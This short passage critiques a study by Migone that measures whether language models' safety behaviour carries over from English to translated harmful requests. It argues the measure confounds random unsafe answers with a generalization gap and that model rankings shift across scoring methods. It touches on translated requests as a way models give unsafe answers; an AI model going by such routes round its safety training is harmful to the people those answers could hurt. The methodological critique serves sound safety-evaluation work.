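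Migone's measure includes only requests that a model answered safely in English, so it can't detect models that do worse in English. It can also show a generalization gap where there is none. If a model gives unsafe answers to a random 20% of harmful requests in every language, it will still give unsafe answers to 20% of the translated requests that it answered safely in English. To correct for this, a tester would have to send the English requests a second time and subtract the share of safe answers that became unsafe. Migone also found that nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of calculating the results from the same responses, so the study is a poor guide to which developer's safety training generalizes best.
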